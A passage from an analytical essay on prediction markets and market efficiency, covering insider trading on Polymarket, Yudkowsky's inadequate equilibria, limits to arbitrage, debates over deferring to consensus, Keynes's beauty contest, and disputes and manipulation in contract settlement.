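The studies disagree partly because they look at different people. Akey and colleagues emphasise those who earned the most, and even Gómez-Cram's group found that only 12% of the biggest winners did better than chance. The biggest winners are not necessarily the most skilled, since a large account can win a fortune on one lucky bet and a small account can be consistently right without earning enough to join them.

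*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation on Polymarket, but cautions that people who take large risks don't necessarily have better information.

Gómez-Cram and his co-authors flagged 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information, about one in 900, but Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the gains of the largest winners. Both can be right, because an insider may greatly affect one price but hardly affect total profits on the platform. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting on an American strike on Iran shortly before it happened on 28 February 2026. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance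 of a strike.

Other traders can spread an insider's information by copying the insider's bets, even if they have no information of their own. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that in markets on major military events, the wallets with the highest returns consistently bet first, and automated traders and large wallets followed. This pattern is consistent with traders watching the blockchain for bets that look like an insider's and copying them. The followers took most of the profits, so some of the biggest winners might have profited from inside information without having it themselves.

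Whether information came from research or from a leak doesn't affect the accuracy of a price, but it does affect the incentive to do research. In Milgrom and Stokey's terms, anyone who trades in a market full of insiders should ask why the other side is so willing to trade.

### A crowd or an informed minority

Gómez-Cram says his findings challenge the idea that prediction markets work through the wisdom of crowds. If he is right, most Polymarket users contribute money rather than knowledge, and someone who defers to the price is mainly deferring to a small group of specialists. Hayek pointed out that anyone who wants to rely on experts must first choose them. In a market nobody has to choose them, because people who think they know better select themselves by risking their own money.

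In Crane and Strumpf's own model, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by the money each trader commits, although they say that prediction markets are not averaging mechanisms at all. The typical trader can have little effect on Kalshi's price only because the weights are so unequal, with 0.2% of users supplying 79% of the volume.

Dispersed knowledge could still be important. The people who know most about a drug trial are unlikely to be those who know most about a football transfer, so the informed minority may change from one question to the next. Tests of skill can also miss someone who trades only once, on something learned at work, because a single good trade looks like luck. But if many ordinary traders had such knowledge, their combined trades should make prices more accurate, and Gómez-Cram reports that they don't.

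How traders correct prices weakens the argument that common opinion can be trusted because markets are accurate. In the market, about 3% of the accounts correct the price, and the others pay them to do it. If a pollster asked all the account holders what they believed, the other 97% would dominate the average. That average could still be accurate if their errors canceled out or if the informed few had already persuaded them, but the market's record isn't evidence that either happened.

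## Errors that nobody can profit from correcting

Informed traders correct prices because they can profit from doing so. Some errors persist, even though they are large and well known, because the people who notice them have no way to make money from that knowledge.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about errors of this kind, in markets and elsewhere. In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks when people can reasonably expect to do better than the experts, and looks for the answer in what the experts and their critics stand to gain.

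### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky uses "efficient" much as economists do and adds two terms of his own.

| Property | Meaning | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | You can't predict the average future change in a price. | The price may turn out to be far too high or too low, but you couldn't have known which. |
| Inexploitable | You can't use what you know to get much more of some resource, such as money, than the people already competing for it. | You may see an error and know its direction. |
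| Adequate | People have already made the improvements available at a stated cost. | More expensive improvements may remain undone. |

Nobody can expect to profit from trading against an efficient price, because nobody can predict how it will change. But a price can also be predictably wrong and still offer no profit, if nobody has a way to bet on the correction.

Adequacy always refers to a particular result at a particular cost. Part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if nobody could point to an obvious, unused way of doing so. It can be inadequate even where competition is fierce. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who will take on any project that earns them two citations per day of work, and funders who will back any project that brings them enough prestige for their money. A cheap treatment that offers few citations and little prestige goes unstudied. Even a researcher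 or funder who cares only about patients can't get it studied, because neither can find a partner willing to take it on.

Yudkowsky's own example is his wife's severe winter depression, which hadn't responded to the standard light box. He found no published trial of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs and hung them around the house. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second. He didn't expect to make money or a reputation from the idea, since many people compete for both, but few were trying to treat his wife. A single recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if this one worked reliably.

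### Prices that nobody can bet against

A trader can profit from an overpriced share by selling it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back after the price falls. The sale also pushes the price down. Nobody can short a particular house, because there is no identical house to buy and return to the lender.

Yudkowsky describes a town where 20,000 people believe that house prices can only rise, and 10,000 houses are for sale. The optimists bid against each other until half of them drop out. Meanwhile, 10,000 investors foresee a fall, but they can only decline to buy. People who own a house can sell it, but only once. If a house were too cheap, any of those investors could buy it, so bargains disappear quickly. The town may therefore have many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones, which is the kind of prediction a real counterexample to efficiency needs.

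Shares in start-ups not yet listed on an exchange have the same problem. Color Labs, a photo-sharing company, raised $41 million from investors while users of an online forum for programmers predicted that it would fail. It later sold its team to Apple for $7 million. The sceptics had no shares to borrow and sell, so they couldn't profit from being right. Commenters predict failure for many start-ups, though, including some that succeed.

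Stock exchanges usually allow short sales, but the shares can be hard to borrow. The economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler documented a striking case in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003). On 2 March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. At the end of the first day, Palm shares cost $95.06 and 3Com shares cost $81.81. The Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth

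1.5 × $95.06 = $142.59,

so investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at about minus $61 a share, although it held about $10 a share in cash and securities.

Newspapers pointed out the discrepancy the next day, but it took about two months to disappear. A trader who bought one 3Com share and sold 1.5 Palm shares short could have expected a large profit with little risk. However, few Palm shares were in circulation, and borrowing them was difficult and expensive. Anyone could work out by simple multiplication that at least one of the two prices was wrong, but most people who knew this could only avoid buying Palm.

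Prediction markets face other obstacles, but they mostly avoid this problem because anyone who thinks a contract is too expensive can bet against it by buying "no".

### A 20-point gap between two exchanges

At one point in the 2016 US presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton's chance of winning was 60% on PredictIt and 80% on Betfair, a larger international exchange. The two figures couldn't both be right. Without fees or restrictions, a trader could have bought Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump for 20 cents on Betfair. The pair would have cost 80 cents and paid $1 whichever candidate won, a return of 25%.

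Americans could use PredictIt but not Betfair. PredictIt also charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, on top of its $850 limit per contract. Suppose Betfair was right and Clinton's chance really was 80%. A winning contract bought at 60 cents paid $1, but the fee on the 40-cent profit reduced this to 96 cents and the withdrawal fee reduced it to 91.2 cents. The average gain per contract was then

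0.80 × 91.2 − 60 = 13 cents,

instead of 20. Yudkowsky also faced income taxes of 37.3%. If he paid them on his winnings and couldn't deduct his losses, the average gain fell to less than 4 cents. The $850 limit allowed about 1,400 contracts, for a total of about $50. His own estimate was not much more than $30, which he didn't think was worth the trouble.

In his terms, the price was inefficient but inexploitable. Trump won, so anyone who made the trade on PredictIt alone lost the whole stake. One election isn't enough to show which exchange had the better estimate, but it illustrates that a person can see that two prices conflict without knowing which to trust.

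### When the people who know better run out of money

Most arbitrageurs, the traders who exploit price discrepancies for a living, manage other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain that clients can't easily tell whether a fund has found a real error, so they judge it by its recent returns. If the error grows before it shrinks, the fund loses money, and clients withdraw just when the opportunity is best.

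Suppose, in their model, that an asset is worth $100 million, but ordinary investors are too gloomy and put only $70 million into it. Arbitrage funds add all of their $20 million, so the asset's market value is $90 million. Then the ordinary investors become gloomier and cut their stake to $60 million. Suppose that for every dollar the funds lose, their clients withdraw another dollar.

The market value now falls by 20%, to $72 million. The funds' holdings drop from $20 million to $16 million, and their clients withdraw another $4 million. That leaves the funds with $12 million, and ordinary investors hold the other $60 million. The asset has gone from 10% too cheap to 28% too cheap, but the people who know this have less money to correct it. If clients had left their money in, the market value would have fallen only to about $77 million.

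Arbitrageurs who foresee this will hold some money back, or avoid betting against errors that might take a long time to disappear. To profit, a trader has to be right about an asset's value and also stay in business until other people agree.

### The cost of waiting

A prediction-market contract has a settlement date, so traders know when they will be paid. But if that date is far off, even a correct bet can be a bad investment.

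Suppose a contract costs 10 cents, the event has a true chance of 2%, and settlement is five years away. Someone who bets against the event pays 90 cents for a 98% chance of receiving $1. The average payout is 98 cents, so the yearly return is

(0.98 / 0.90)^(1/5) − 1 = 1.7%.

A safe bond that pays 4% a year would turn the same 90 cents into about $1.09. A bet against the event would match the bond only if it cost about 80.5 cents or less, so the contract would have to rise above 19 cents. A well-informed buyer would pay at most 1.6 cents for the contract. Between 1.6 and 19 cents, people who know the true chance have no reason to trade, and the price depends on everyone else. If settlement were only a month away, someone who paid 90 cents for the bet would expect to gain almost 9%, and the error would probably not last.

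The sceptic could sell before settlement if the price fell. But that requires other traders to change their minds early, and Shleifer and Vishny described the risk that they won't.

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that prices on the exchange Intrade were fairly well calibrated close to settlement, but that for distant events, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. They studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets.

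Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. At 4% interest, the person who bet against the 10-cent contract would earn roughly the bond's return plus the expected gain on the bet. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. When Maresca studied the policy in February 2026, too few long-term contracts had settled to test it on real prices, so he simulated a market in which the traders were large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

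The simulated contracts settled after either four days or two years, with or without interest. Maresca knew the true probabilities and gave traders the same information in the short and long markets, which separated the cost of waiting from the difficulty of predicting distant events. Without interest, the longer wait reduced the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 74.9% to 16.9%. Interest raised it to 61.6% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy.

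But the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, so there was little accuracy to restore. Page and Clemen had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points, and an extension of an earlier theoretical model predicted about 6. Economists may have exaggerated the problem, or language models may trade more sensibly than people do. Other researchers have found that bubbles are smaller in markets made up of language models than in human markets, so the low figure may not carry over to Kalshi or Polymarket.

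The interest also depends on the current value of a position, not on what the trader paid. If someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, they earn interest on $250 instead of $500. Traders who bet against a popular mistake therefore earn less interest as the mistake gets worse.

### The Bank of Japan

Nobody outside the Bank of Japan could correct its policy by trading, because the policy isn't a price. Before 2013, Yudkowsky believed the bank was creating too little money, costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. He had followed the arguments of economists who wrote blogs, particularly Scott Sumner, rather than working this out himself. A friend he calls John asked how he could know, when slow growth had other possible causes, such as Japan's ageing population and heavy regulation, and the people in charge of the country's money were specialists.

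Yudkowsky replied by asking who would gain from fixing the mistake. Investors who agreed with the critics had already marked down Japanese shares, so he couldn't expect to profit by selling them. Selling them wouldn't have changed the policy either, because only the bank could do that. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. Share prices could therefore be efficient while the policy they reflected was badly wrong.

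In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's inflation-adjusted output had been falling and then grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation that the bank had been creating too little money. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the following decade.

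Sumner answered that the policy probably did help. Share prices rose, unemployment fell to low levels, and growth held up even though the working-age population was shrinking faster. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was too high a figure. Barnett agreed that the bank should have created more money.

This correction does not undermine the argument about incentives, which is only that a bad policy could have lasted. But Yudkowsky also used the case to show that a careful amateur could confidently recognise such a policy, and it is poor evidence for that. He may have chosen the right economist to believe, but he misread how the economy behaved both before and after the change.

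### The case for deferring anyway

A consensus may be more accurate than the person who doubts it, even when nobody can profit from correcting it. So even if errors last where nobody gains by correcting them, that alone doesn't justify people in making up their own minds about central banking, medicine and most other subjects outside the stock exchange. Finney's *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, for example, recommends deferring to the majority by default, for reasons that don't depend on profit.

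Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, defends a stronger rule that relies on experts instead of the general public. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one epistemic peer, someone as likely as you to judge the question correctly. Under this rule, you should believe the experts where they agree and have little confidence in any answer where they don't.

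He imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After sharing all their arguments, Adam puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knows only that they are equally good judges should say 60%. Adam should say 60% too, because his reasons for believing it is an oak have already gone into his 80%. If he moved back toward 80%, he would be counting them twice.

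The simple average works here because neither person has private evidence. Lewis acknowledges that averaging can fail when people have separate evidence. For example, two estimates of 70% may together justify 84%, but their average is still 70%.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga gives a different argument for giving peers equal weight. Suppose that you and a friend who is an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of your own verdict each time, then after 100 disagreements you would believe that you had been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would be convinced that you were the better judge without having checked a single result. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should have given your friend's verdicts the same weight as yours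 from the start.

Giving two opinions equal weight doesn't always mean averaging them. If two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably stay confident, because even before doing the sum, that person would have expected an answer that seemed absurd to be wrong.

Elga also thinks people have fewer peers than they suppose. Two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion. By this reasoning, people don't have to suspend judgment on every controversial subject. But Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way, and an outsider with no opinion on souls would have no reason to favour either of them. Elga's rule therefore requires the least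 deference on the subjects where people disagree most.

Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* makes a milder proposal, offering rough practical guidelines that allow exceptions. As Lewis describes it, people should start from the shared common sense of a well-qualified elite and hesitate to leave it without good reason.

Lewis knows that experts can be biased, but he thinks that critics who find a bias in a field such as economics usually fail to explain why an amateur would suffer less from it. A biased process can also lead toward the truth. For example, a drug company wants evidence that its product works, and such evidence is easier to get if the product does work. Lewis adds that people with a reputation for correct contrarian views seem to be right more often than chance would predict, but still less than half the time.

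### Deferring only where correction pays

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky says he would defer to the market rather than trust his own reasoning about how two large companies' share prices will move relative to each other over the next few months. Firms pay highly trained people to find errors in such prices, and they soon learn whether those people were right. Anyone who finds an error can make a lot of money from a trade that also corrects it, and no committee can stop them. The Bank of Japan met almost none of these conditions.

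He rejects deferring elsewhere as well merely because you might be overrating yourself. He mainly objects that this makes people ignore what they know about their own reliability. Most people who are dreaming don't realise it, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep. From those facts alone, you would have to put the chance that you are dreaming now at about a third, but you can do better by using everything else you know about your situation. Similarly, someone who has practised forecasting and kept score should use that record, even though many people wrongly believe they forecast well.

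Yudkowsky also asks why supporters of deference don't adopt the majority's belief in God. If they may reject that majority, they are trusting their own judgment about when to defer. Lewis replies that he puts the chance that God exists at about 10%. He gives little weight to the number of believers because they didn't reach their belief independently. But to get this figure he had to decide which groups to trust and how far to discount each, and he admits that such choices come close to judging the question itself.

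Yudkowsky claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. He expects most people to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, even after years of work. He thinks they might combine existing minority views into something useful for themselves about once a year. Choosing a side in a dispute between experts is much easier, and he likens it to picking the likely winner of a race instead of running in it.

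Sumner, the economist whose side he chose, is more modest about his own position. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner writes that economists like him should keep arguing for what they believe, but that any of them who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own.

### Telling one situation from the other

Yudkowsky's rule is useful only if people can tell whether a situation resembles the stock market or the Bank of Japan. He concedes that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can invent a story about bad incentives for almost any institution. He made this mistake himself with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted but not yet found. Criticism of a different area of physics had led him to think theorists might be unreliable, so he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the particle, and lost.

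According to *Book review* (2017) on the blog Bayesian Investor, someone would probably have fixed a failing institution already if the solution were obvious to the average voter, so people who claim to see the solution need decent evidence that they are better judges than average.

The Japanese example can't provide that evidence. Yudkowsky himself calls both it and the story about the light bulbs "cherry-picked". He also grants that it was an unfair test, because governments are most likely to try proposals of his that already have respectable support, and Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. One reader of the chapter illustrated the problem with a hypothetical person who has 50 ideas for government policy. Governments try 10 of them and 8 succeed, which looks like excellent judgment, but 30 of the untried ideas may have been so bad that any expert would have rejected them.

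How often a dissenter is right depends heavily on how reliable the consensus is in that field. Suppose a consensus is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a careful reader notices 60% of its errors but also objects to 20% of its correct views. This reader dissents 28 times and is right 12 times, or 43% of the time. That is about twice as good as dissenting at random and fits Lewis's description of successful contrarians. The reader would still have done better to defer. If the consensus is right on only 60 questions, the same reader dissents 36 times and is right 24 times, or 67% of the time.

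Dissenters have to show that they are good at spotting errors and that the field contains enough errors to spot. Bad incentives explain how errors could survive, but not how many there are. Officials and doctors may also care about being right even when they aren't paid for it. People who recommend deferring to a consensus have to show that it is accurate even though nobody profits from correcting it, and that its supporters didn't simply copy one another. So far, neither side has much such evidence. Lewis relies on his impression of a few well-known contrarians, and Yudkowsky relies on anecdotes.

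Yudkowsky and Lewis both suggest betting as a way to find out. Yudkowsky recommends it because a lost bet makes a mistake hard to ignore. Lewis describes a scheme from Pablo Stafforini in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion moves substantially toward the contrarian's, and otherwise the contrarian pays. The scheme would have given the Bank of Japan's critics a small way to gain from a good argument, although an expert who shared the bank's mistake might have ruled against them.

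## What traders are paid to predict, and how it differs from the truth

Someone who notices an error can profit by betting against it only if the bet is settled in line with their view. A shareholder who plans to sell next month will get whatever buyers offer then. The holder of a prediction-market contract gets $1 if the people who apply its rules decide that the event happened. Both have good reason to predict what other people will decide, but knowing the truth helps them only to the extent that those decisions follow it.

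### Weapons in Iraq

In 2003 the Dublin exchange TradeSports offered contracts that paid if someone found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by a certain date. The American government had gone to war that March insisting that the weapons existed. Midas Oracle's blog post *Irak WMDs prediction markets* quotes the economists Erik Snowberg, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who note that the price at times exceeded 80% of the payout, though nobody ever found the weapons. On 30 July CNN/Money (2003) gave the price for a discovery by the end of September as 21%, and Reason magazine found the July contract selling for $5 out of a possible $100.

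The high early prices may still have been efficient. Traders had the government's public case, which was confident and wrong, and almost nobody could check it. Even Saddam Hussein's top commanders might have bet on the wrong side. Midas Oracle quotes a New York Times report that they had been relying on weapons of mass destruction, and learned from him only three months before the war that there were none.

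Evidence against the weapons also built up slowly, because they could be absent from almost everywhere and still exist somewhere. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they exist, and that a month of searching would find them half the time if they did. After a month without a discovery, the chance that they exist is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 67%.

If no discovery is made, the probability falls from 80% to 67% after one month, 50% after two and 33% after three. At the start, however, the expected change over the first month was zero. There was a 40% chance of a discovery, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and a 60% chance of the fall to 67%, and 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 67 is about 80. The steady decline can therefore look like a crowd reluctantly giving up a mistake even though nobody could have predicted at the start which way the average would move.

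It is harder to say whether the real price was efficient. A listener quoted on Midas Oracle remembers Wolfers using this market in a talk as an example of inefficient pricing. One market isn't enough to tell, because even if prices are accurate, events priced at 80% should fail to happen one time in five. A proper test would check whether many contracts on the discovery of hidden things were regularly overpriced. Even then, as the listener points out, the overpricing might only reflect the money that people have to tie up to bet against a discovery.

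Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz later wrote that the market had no information to aggregate, since people in Iraq who might have known something were unlikely to be trading. Robin Hanson objected in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that traders had plenty of cheap clues and probably used them. Direct knowledge of Iraqi weapons programmes also existed, he said, but it cost far more to obtain than the market was offering. In his view, a market has not failed if it supplies only as much information as people pay for.

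Hanson is right about the mechanism, but his defence doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the price, because an 80% price based on newspaper reports looks the same as one based on inspections. A commenter on his post points out that a market with too small a subsidy can seem to work properly and still predict badly, and that it may be hard to know how large a subsidy would be enough.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz had earlier called the market "as susceptible as general public opinion to being misled". *Beware of Information Porn* advised readers not to disagree with the consensus on the basis of public evidence, because the consensus already reflects it. In 2003 the consensus was wrong, probably because it reflected the public evidence.

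### Keynes's newspaper competition

The traders in Iraqi weapons contracts were trying to predict a discovery. Most people who buy shares will later sell them, so they also have to predict what other people will pay. Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that a buyer who believes an investment is worth 30 is not sensible to pay 25 for it if he also expects the market to value it at 20 in three months.

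Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choices come closest to the average preference of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win ignores their own taste and picks the faces that others will probably like. But the others are doing the same, so the entrant has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes believed some people go several steps further.

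A patient investor could ignore this game and profit at the players' expense by buying what is worth more than it costs. Keynes agreed that such investors exist and that it matters greatly whether they predominate. But he thought their work was harder than guessing what the crowd would do and required more money in reserve to survive bad periods. They would also look rash to the committees and boards that manage investment funds. In Keynes's view, an investor who loses money by doing what everyone else does keeps a better reputation than one who makes money by ignoring them.

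Keynes also wrote that ordinary investors treat the existing price as uniquely correct given what people know, although nobody knows enough to justify this. Investing feels safe as long as everyone does the same, but when opinion shifts, few people have firm enough convictions to hold the price steady. These investors defer to the market much as Finney later recommended deferring to the majority, but Keynes regarded their deference as a convention with weak foundations.

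### How the truth loses weight

Keynes's metaphor does not explain why resale should change what traders predict. The last person to hold an asset receives what it is really worth. The second-to-last holder should therefore predict that value, the holder before that should predict the prediction, and so on back to the present. If everyone had the same information, each of these predictions would equal the asset's expected value, and resale would make no difference.

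Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, showed that this reasoning breaks down when people know different things. Suppose an asset is worth θ. Everyone sees the same public report y, and each trader i also has a private report x_i, which equals θ plus a random error. The two kinds of report are equally precise, so each trader's best estimate of the value is

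(y + x_i) / 2.

With many traders, the private errors cancel, and the average estimate is (y + θ)/2. The truth gets a weight of 1/2.

Now suppose traders want to predict this average estimate instead. Each of them knows y but has to estimate θ, so the best prediction is

y/2 + (1/2) × (y + x_i)/2 = (3/4)y + (1/4)x_i.

The average of these predictions gives the truth a weight of 1/4. If traders then predict that average, the weight falls to 1/8. The table shows the results when the public report gives a value of 100 and the asset is worth 140.

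| What traders predict | Weight on the truth | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the asset | 1/2 | 120 |
| The average estimate of the value | 1/4 | 110 |
| The average prediction of that average | 1/8 | 105 |

Nobody in this example is foolish or dishonest. A private report is as good a guide to the asset's value as the public one, but a worse guide to what other people think, because they haven't seen it. More precise private reports slow the decline but don't stop it. If they are three times as precise as the public one, the weights are 3/4, 9/16 and 27/64.

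Even the first average, 120, is much too low. If the traders shared their private reports, the errors would cancel and they would learn that the asset is worth 140. Each trader is right to give the public report some weight, but the average of their estimates gives it far too much.

If each day's price equals the average expectation of the next day's price, the price starts at 105 with three trading days left and climbs to 110, then 120, before the asset pays 140. In this simple version, an alert trader could work out the true value from the first price. The full model therefore adds random changes in supply, which hide part of the information, and lets traders learn from past prices. Allen and colleagues found that prices still react more slowly to changes in an asset's value than the traders' average estimate does.

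Allen and colleagues' result depends on traders selling after one period. They defend this assumption as a way to bring out a concern that longer-lived investors share, particularly when professionals manage other people's money. The effect should be weaker where more traders can wait to sell.

### Do share prices move too much?

If resale pulls prices away from value, price movements might show it. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted because people prefer money now to money later. In 1981 the economist Robert Shiller used American share prices and dividends going back to 1871 to calculate what shares would have been worth each year to someone who knew the later dividends, and compared this with the actual price.

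A good forecast varies less than the thing it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on half of all days and 70% on the other half, and is right about both kinds of day. The forecasts have a variance of 0.04. The outcomes, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, have a variance of 0.25. The remaining 0.21 comes from what the forecaster couldn't foresee. In the same way, if p is an efficient price and p* is the value with perfect foresight,

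variance of p* = variance of p + variance of the forecast error.

The price should therefore vary less than p*, but Shiller found that it varied far more. By his measures, share prices moved five to thirteen times as much as news about dividends could explain.

Fama answered that the calculation assumes investors always require the same return. If a share will pay $4 next year and its dividend grows by 2% a year, an investor who requires 6% will pay

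$4 / (0.06 − 0.02) = $100.

An investor who requires a 7% return will pay only $80 for the same dividends. People may reasonably demand higher returns in a recession, when their jobs are at risk, and prices would then swing widely without anyone making a mistake. Fama accepted that tests like Shiller's show changes in required returns, but he denied that they could show whether the changes were rational.

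Any test of market efficiency, including one based on a trading rule that seems to beat the market, also tests a theory of normal returns. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Reed College's *An Inefficient Truth* (2012) quotes Fama's 1991 statement that "market efficiency per se is not testable". The article, which reviews a paper by the law professor Charles Collier, compares the problem to watching a car swerve without knowing whether to blame the car or the driver. Collier concludes that nobody can confirm or refute the efficient-market hypothesis.

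Some pricing errors are visible without any theory of returns. When investors valued 3Com, excluding its stake in Palm, at minus $61 a share, no required return could explain both companies' share prices. But such clear comparisons are rare, and the dispute between Shiller and Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, remains open for the market as a whole.

A more basic difficulty, which Frydman and Goldberg (2010) credit in *Efficient Markets* to the economist Stephen LeRoy, is that the price fully reflects investors' information as they interpret it, whatever they believe. Suppose investors who require a 6% return raise their forecast of dividend growth from 1% to 2% for no good reason. They would bid an $80 share up to $100, at which point they would again expect a 6% return. Calling the market efficient therefore means something only if investors' forecasts match what happens.

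Frydman and Goldberg doubt that anyone could make this comparison properly for shares. They deny that there is a "true" value for competition to discover, because a company's prospects depend on future inventions and policies that nobody can list in advance. Dividends do arrive eventually, though, and a long enough record of them could at least show whether investors had been too hopeful on average.

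### When the contract pays a fixed sum

Prediction markets make the test much easier. A contract's true value becomes known when it expires, which reduces the joint-hypothesis problem (Borghesi, 2007). Tetlock, a finance economist, studied TradeSports contracts that made a single payment at the end of one day. Many carried almost no risk tied to the wider economy, so investors had little reason to demand an extra return, and he could measure errors by comparing prices with payouts. Known payouts also let researchers check calibration.

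A fixed payout also lets a patient trader avoid Keynes's competition. Someone who buys at 25 cents and is right that the chance of payment is 30% gains 5 cents on average by holding to the end, even if the price first drops to 20 cents. Someone who has to sell at 20 cents loses 5 cents, like the buyer in Keynes's example.

Many traders sell early. In 2003, contracts on Hillary Clinton winning the 2004 Democratic nomination stayed expensive even though she had said publicly that she was not a candidate. Traders seemed to be discussing where the price would go next more than whether she would run, although some may have had contacts in her campaign.

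Sethi's *Guessing Games* describes how a trader can profit from resale without knowing anything about the event. If people believe that insiders are active in a market, the trader can place bets that look like an insider's and wait for others to copy them. Suppose the trader buys 10,000 contracts at an average of 22 cents, and the copying raises the price enough to sell them at an average of 30 cents. The trader makes $800 regardless of how the event turns out. If the chance of the event was 20% throughout, those who buy at 30 cents and hold until settlement will lose an average of 10 cents per contract.

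### Who decides what happened

A trader who holds a contract until it settles doesn't depend on other traders' opinions, but does depend on whoever settles it. Exchanges have to turn a question into a rule that someone can apply. The Iraq contracts, for example, were on whether anyone would find the weapons by a given date, because nobody could have settled a contract on whether the weapons existed. If the weapons had existed but stayed hidden, traders who bet on "no" would still have been paid.

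More precise rules can also make a question less interesting. In 2003 an exchange offered one contract on whether the United Nations would pass another resolution on Iraq and one on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of office by 30 June. The Saddam contract attracted much more trading, although its rule was less clear. The exchange had to define "out of office", and it chose to define it as losing control of the centre of Baghdad.

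In one of Polymarket's largest disputes, traders had bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, and several news organisations called the outfit a suit. Polymarket refers disputes to UMA, a separate system in which the holders of a digital token vote on the answer. In July, after more than $200 million of trading, the token holders settled the contract as "no".

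UMA's voters earn a reward for voting with the eventual majority and lose a little of their stake for voting against it. The idea is that people who vote separately will settle on the truth because it is the most obvious thing to agree on, and this works well when the truth is obvious. But a voter who thinks Zelensky wore a suit, and expects most of the others to say he didn't, does better by voting "no". This puts the voters in the same position as the readers in Keynes's competition. A trader who was certain that Zelensky wore a suit, but saw only a 20% chance that the voters would vote that way, should have paid no more than 20 cents for "yes".

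Computational Complexity's blog post *A Predictions Markets Mess* (2006) reported an earlier dispute of this kind, over a TradeSports contract on North Korean missiles. North Korea had launched missiles that July, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, and the exchange ruled that the department had not given it.

Disputes also tend to disappear from view. *Prediction Laundering* (Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes how users argue over settlements on outside sites such as Discord, while Polymarket itself ends up showing the result without the dispute. The study drew on four months of observing Polymarket and interviews with 27 people as they browsed its markets. Ten of the 27 were new to cryptocurrency, so the study is better evidence of how outsiders read the site than of how often disputes occur. But anyone who later measures the accuracy of the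 suit contract from the official record will count "no" as the truth.

Sometimes the settlement of a bet depends on a single report. In March 2026, the details of one journalist's article decided a Polymarket bet on whether Iran had carried out a strike on a particular day, and people who stood to lose pressed him to change it. Soon afterwards, Polymarket's international site banned users from trading on events they can influence.

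### Trading to change the answer

Some traders have found it easier to change a price than a news report. A person who distorts a contract's price to mislead others usually has to trade at a loss. But if the contract pays according to another price, such as Bitcoin's, a trader can buy the contract and then push that price in the direction that makes the contract pay.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute period at or above where it started, and a new period begins every five minutes. The settlement price combined prices from many exchanges, but a large purchase on Binance, the biggest one, could still move it because traders quickly remove price differences between exchanges.

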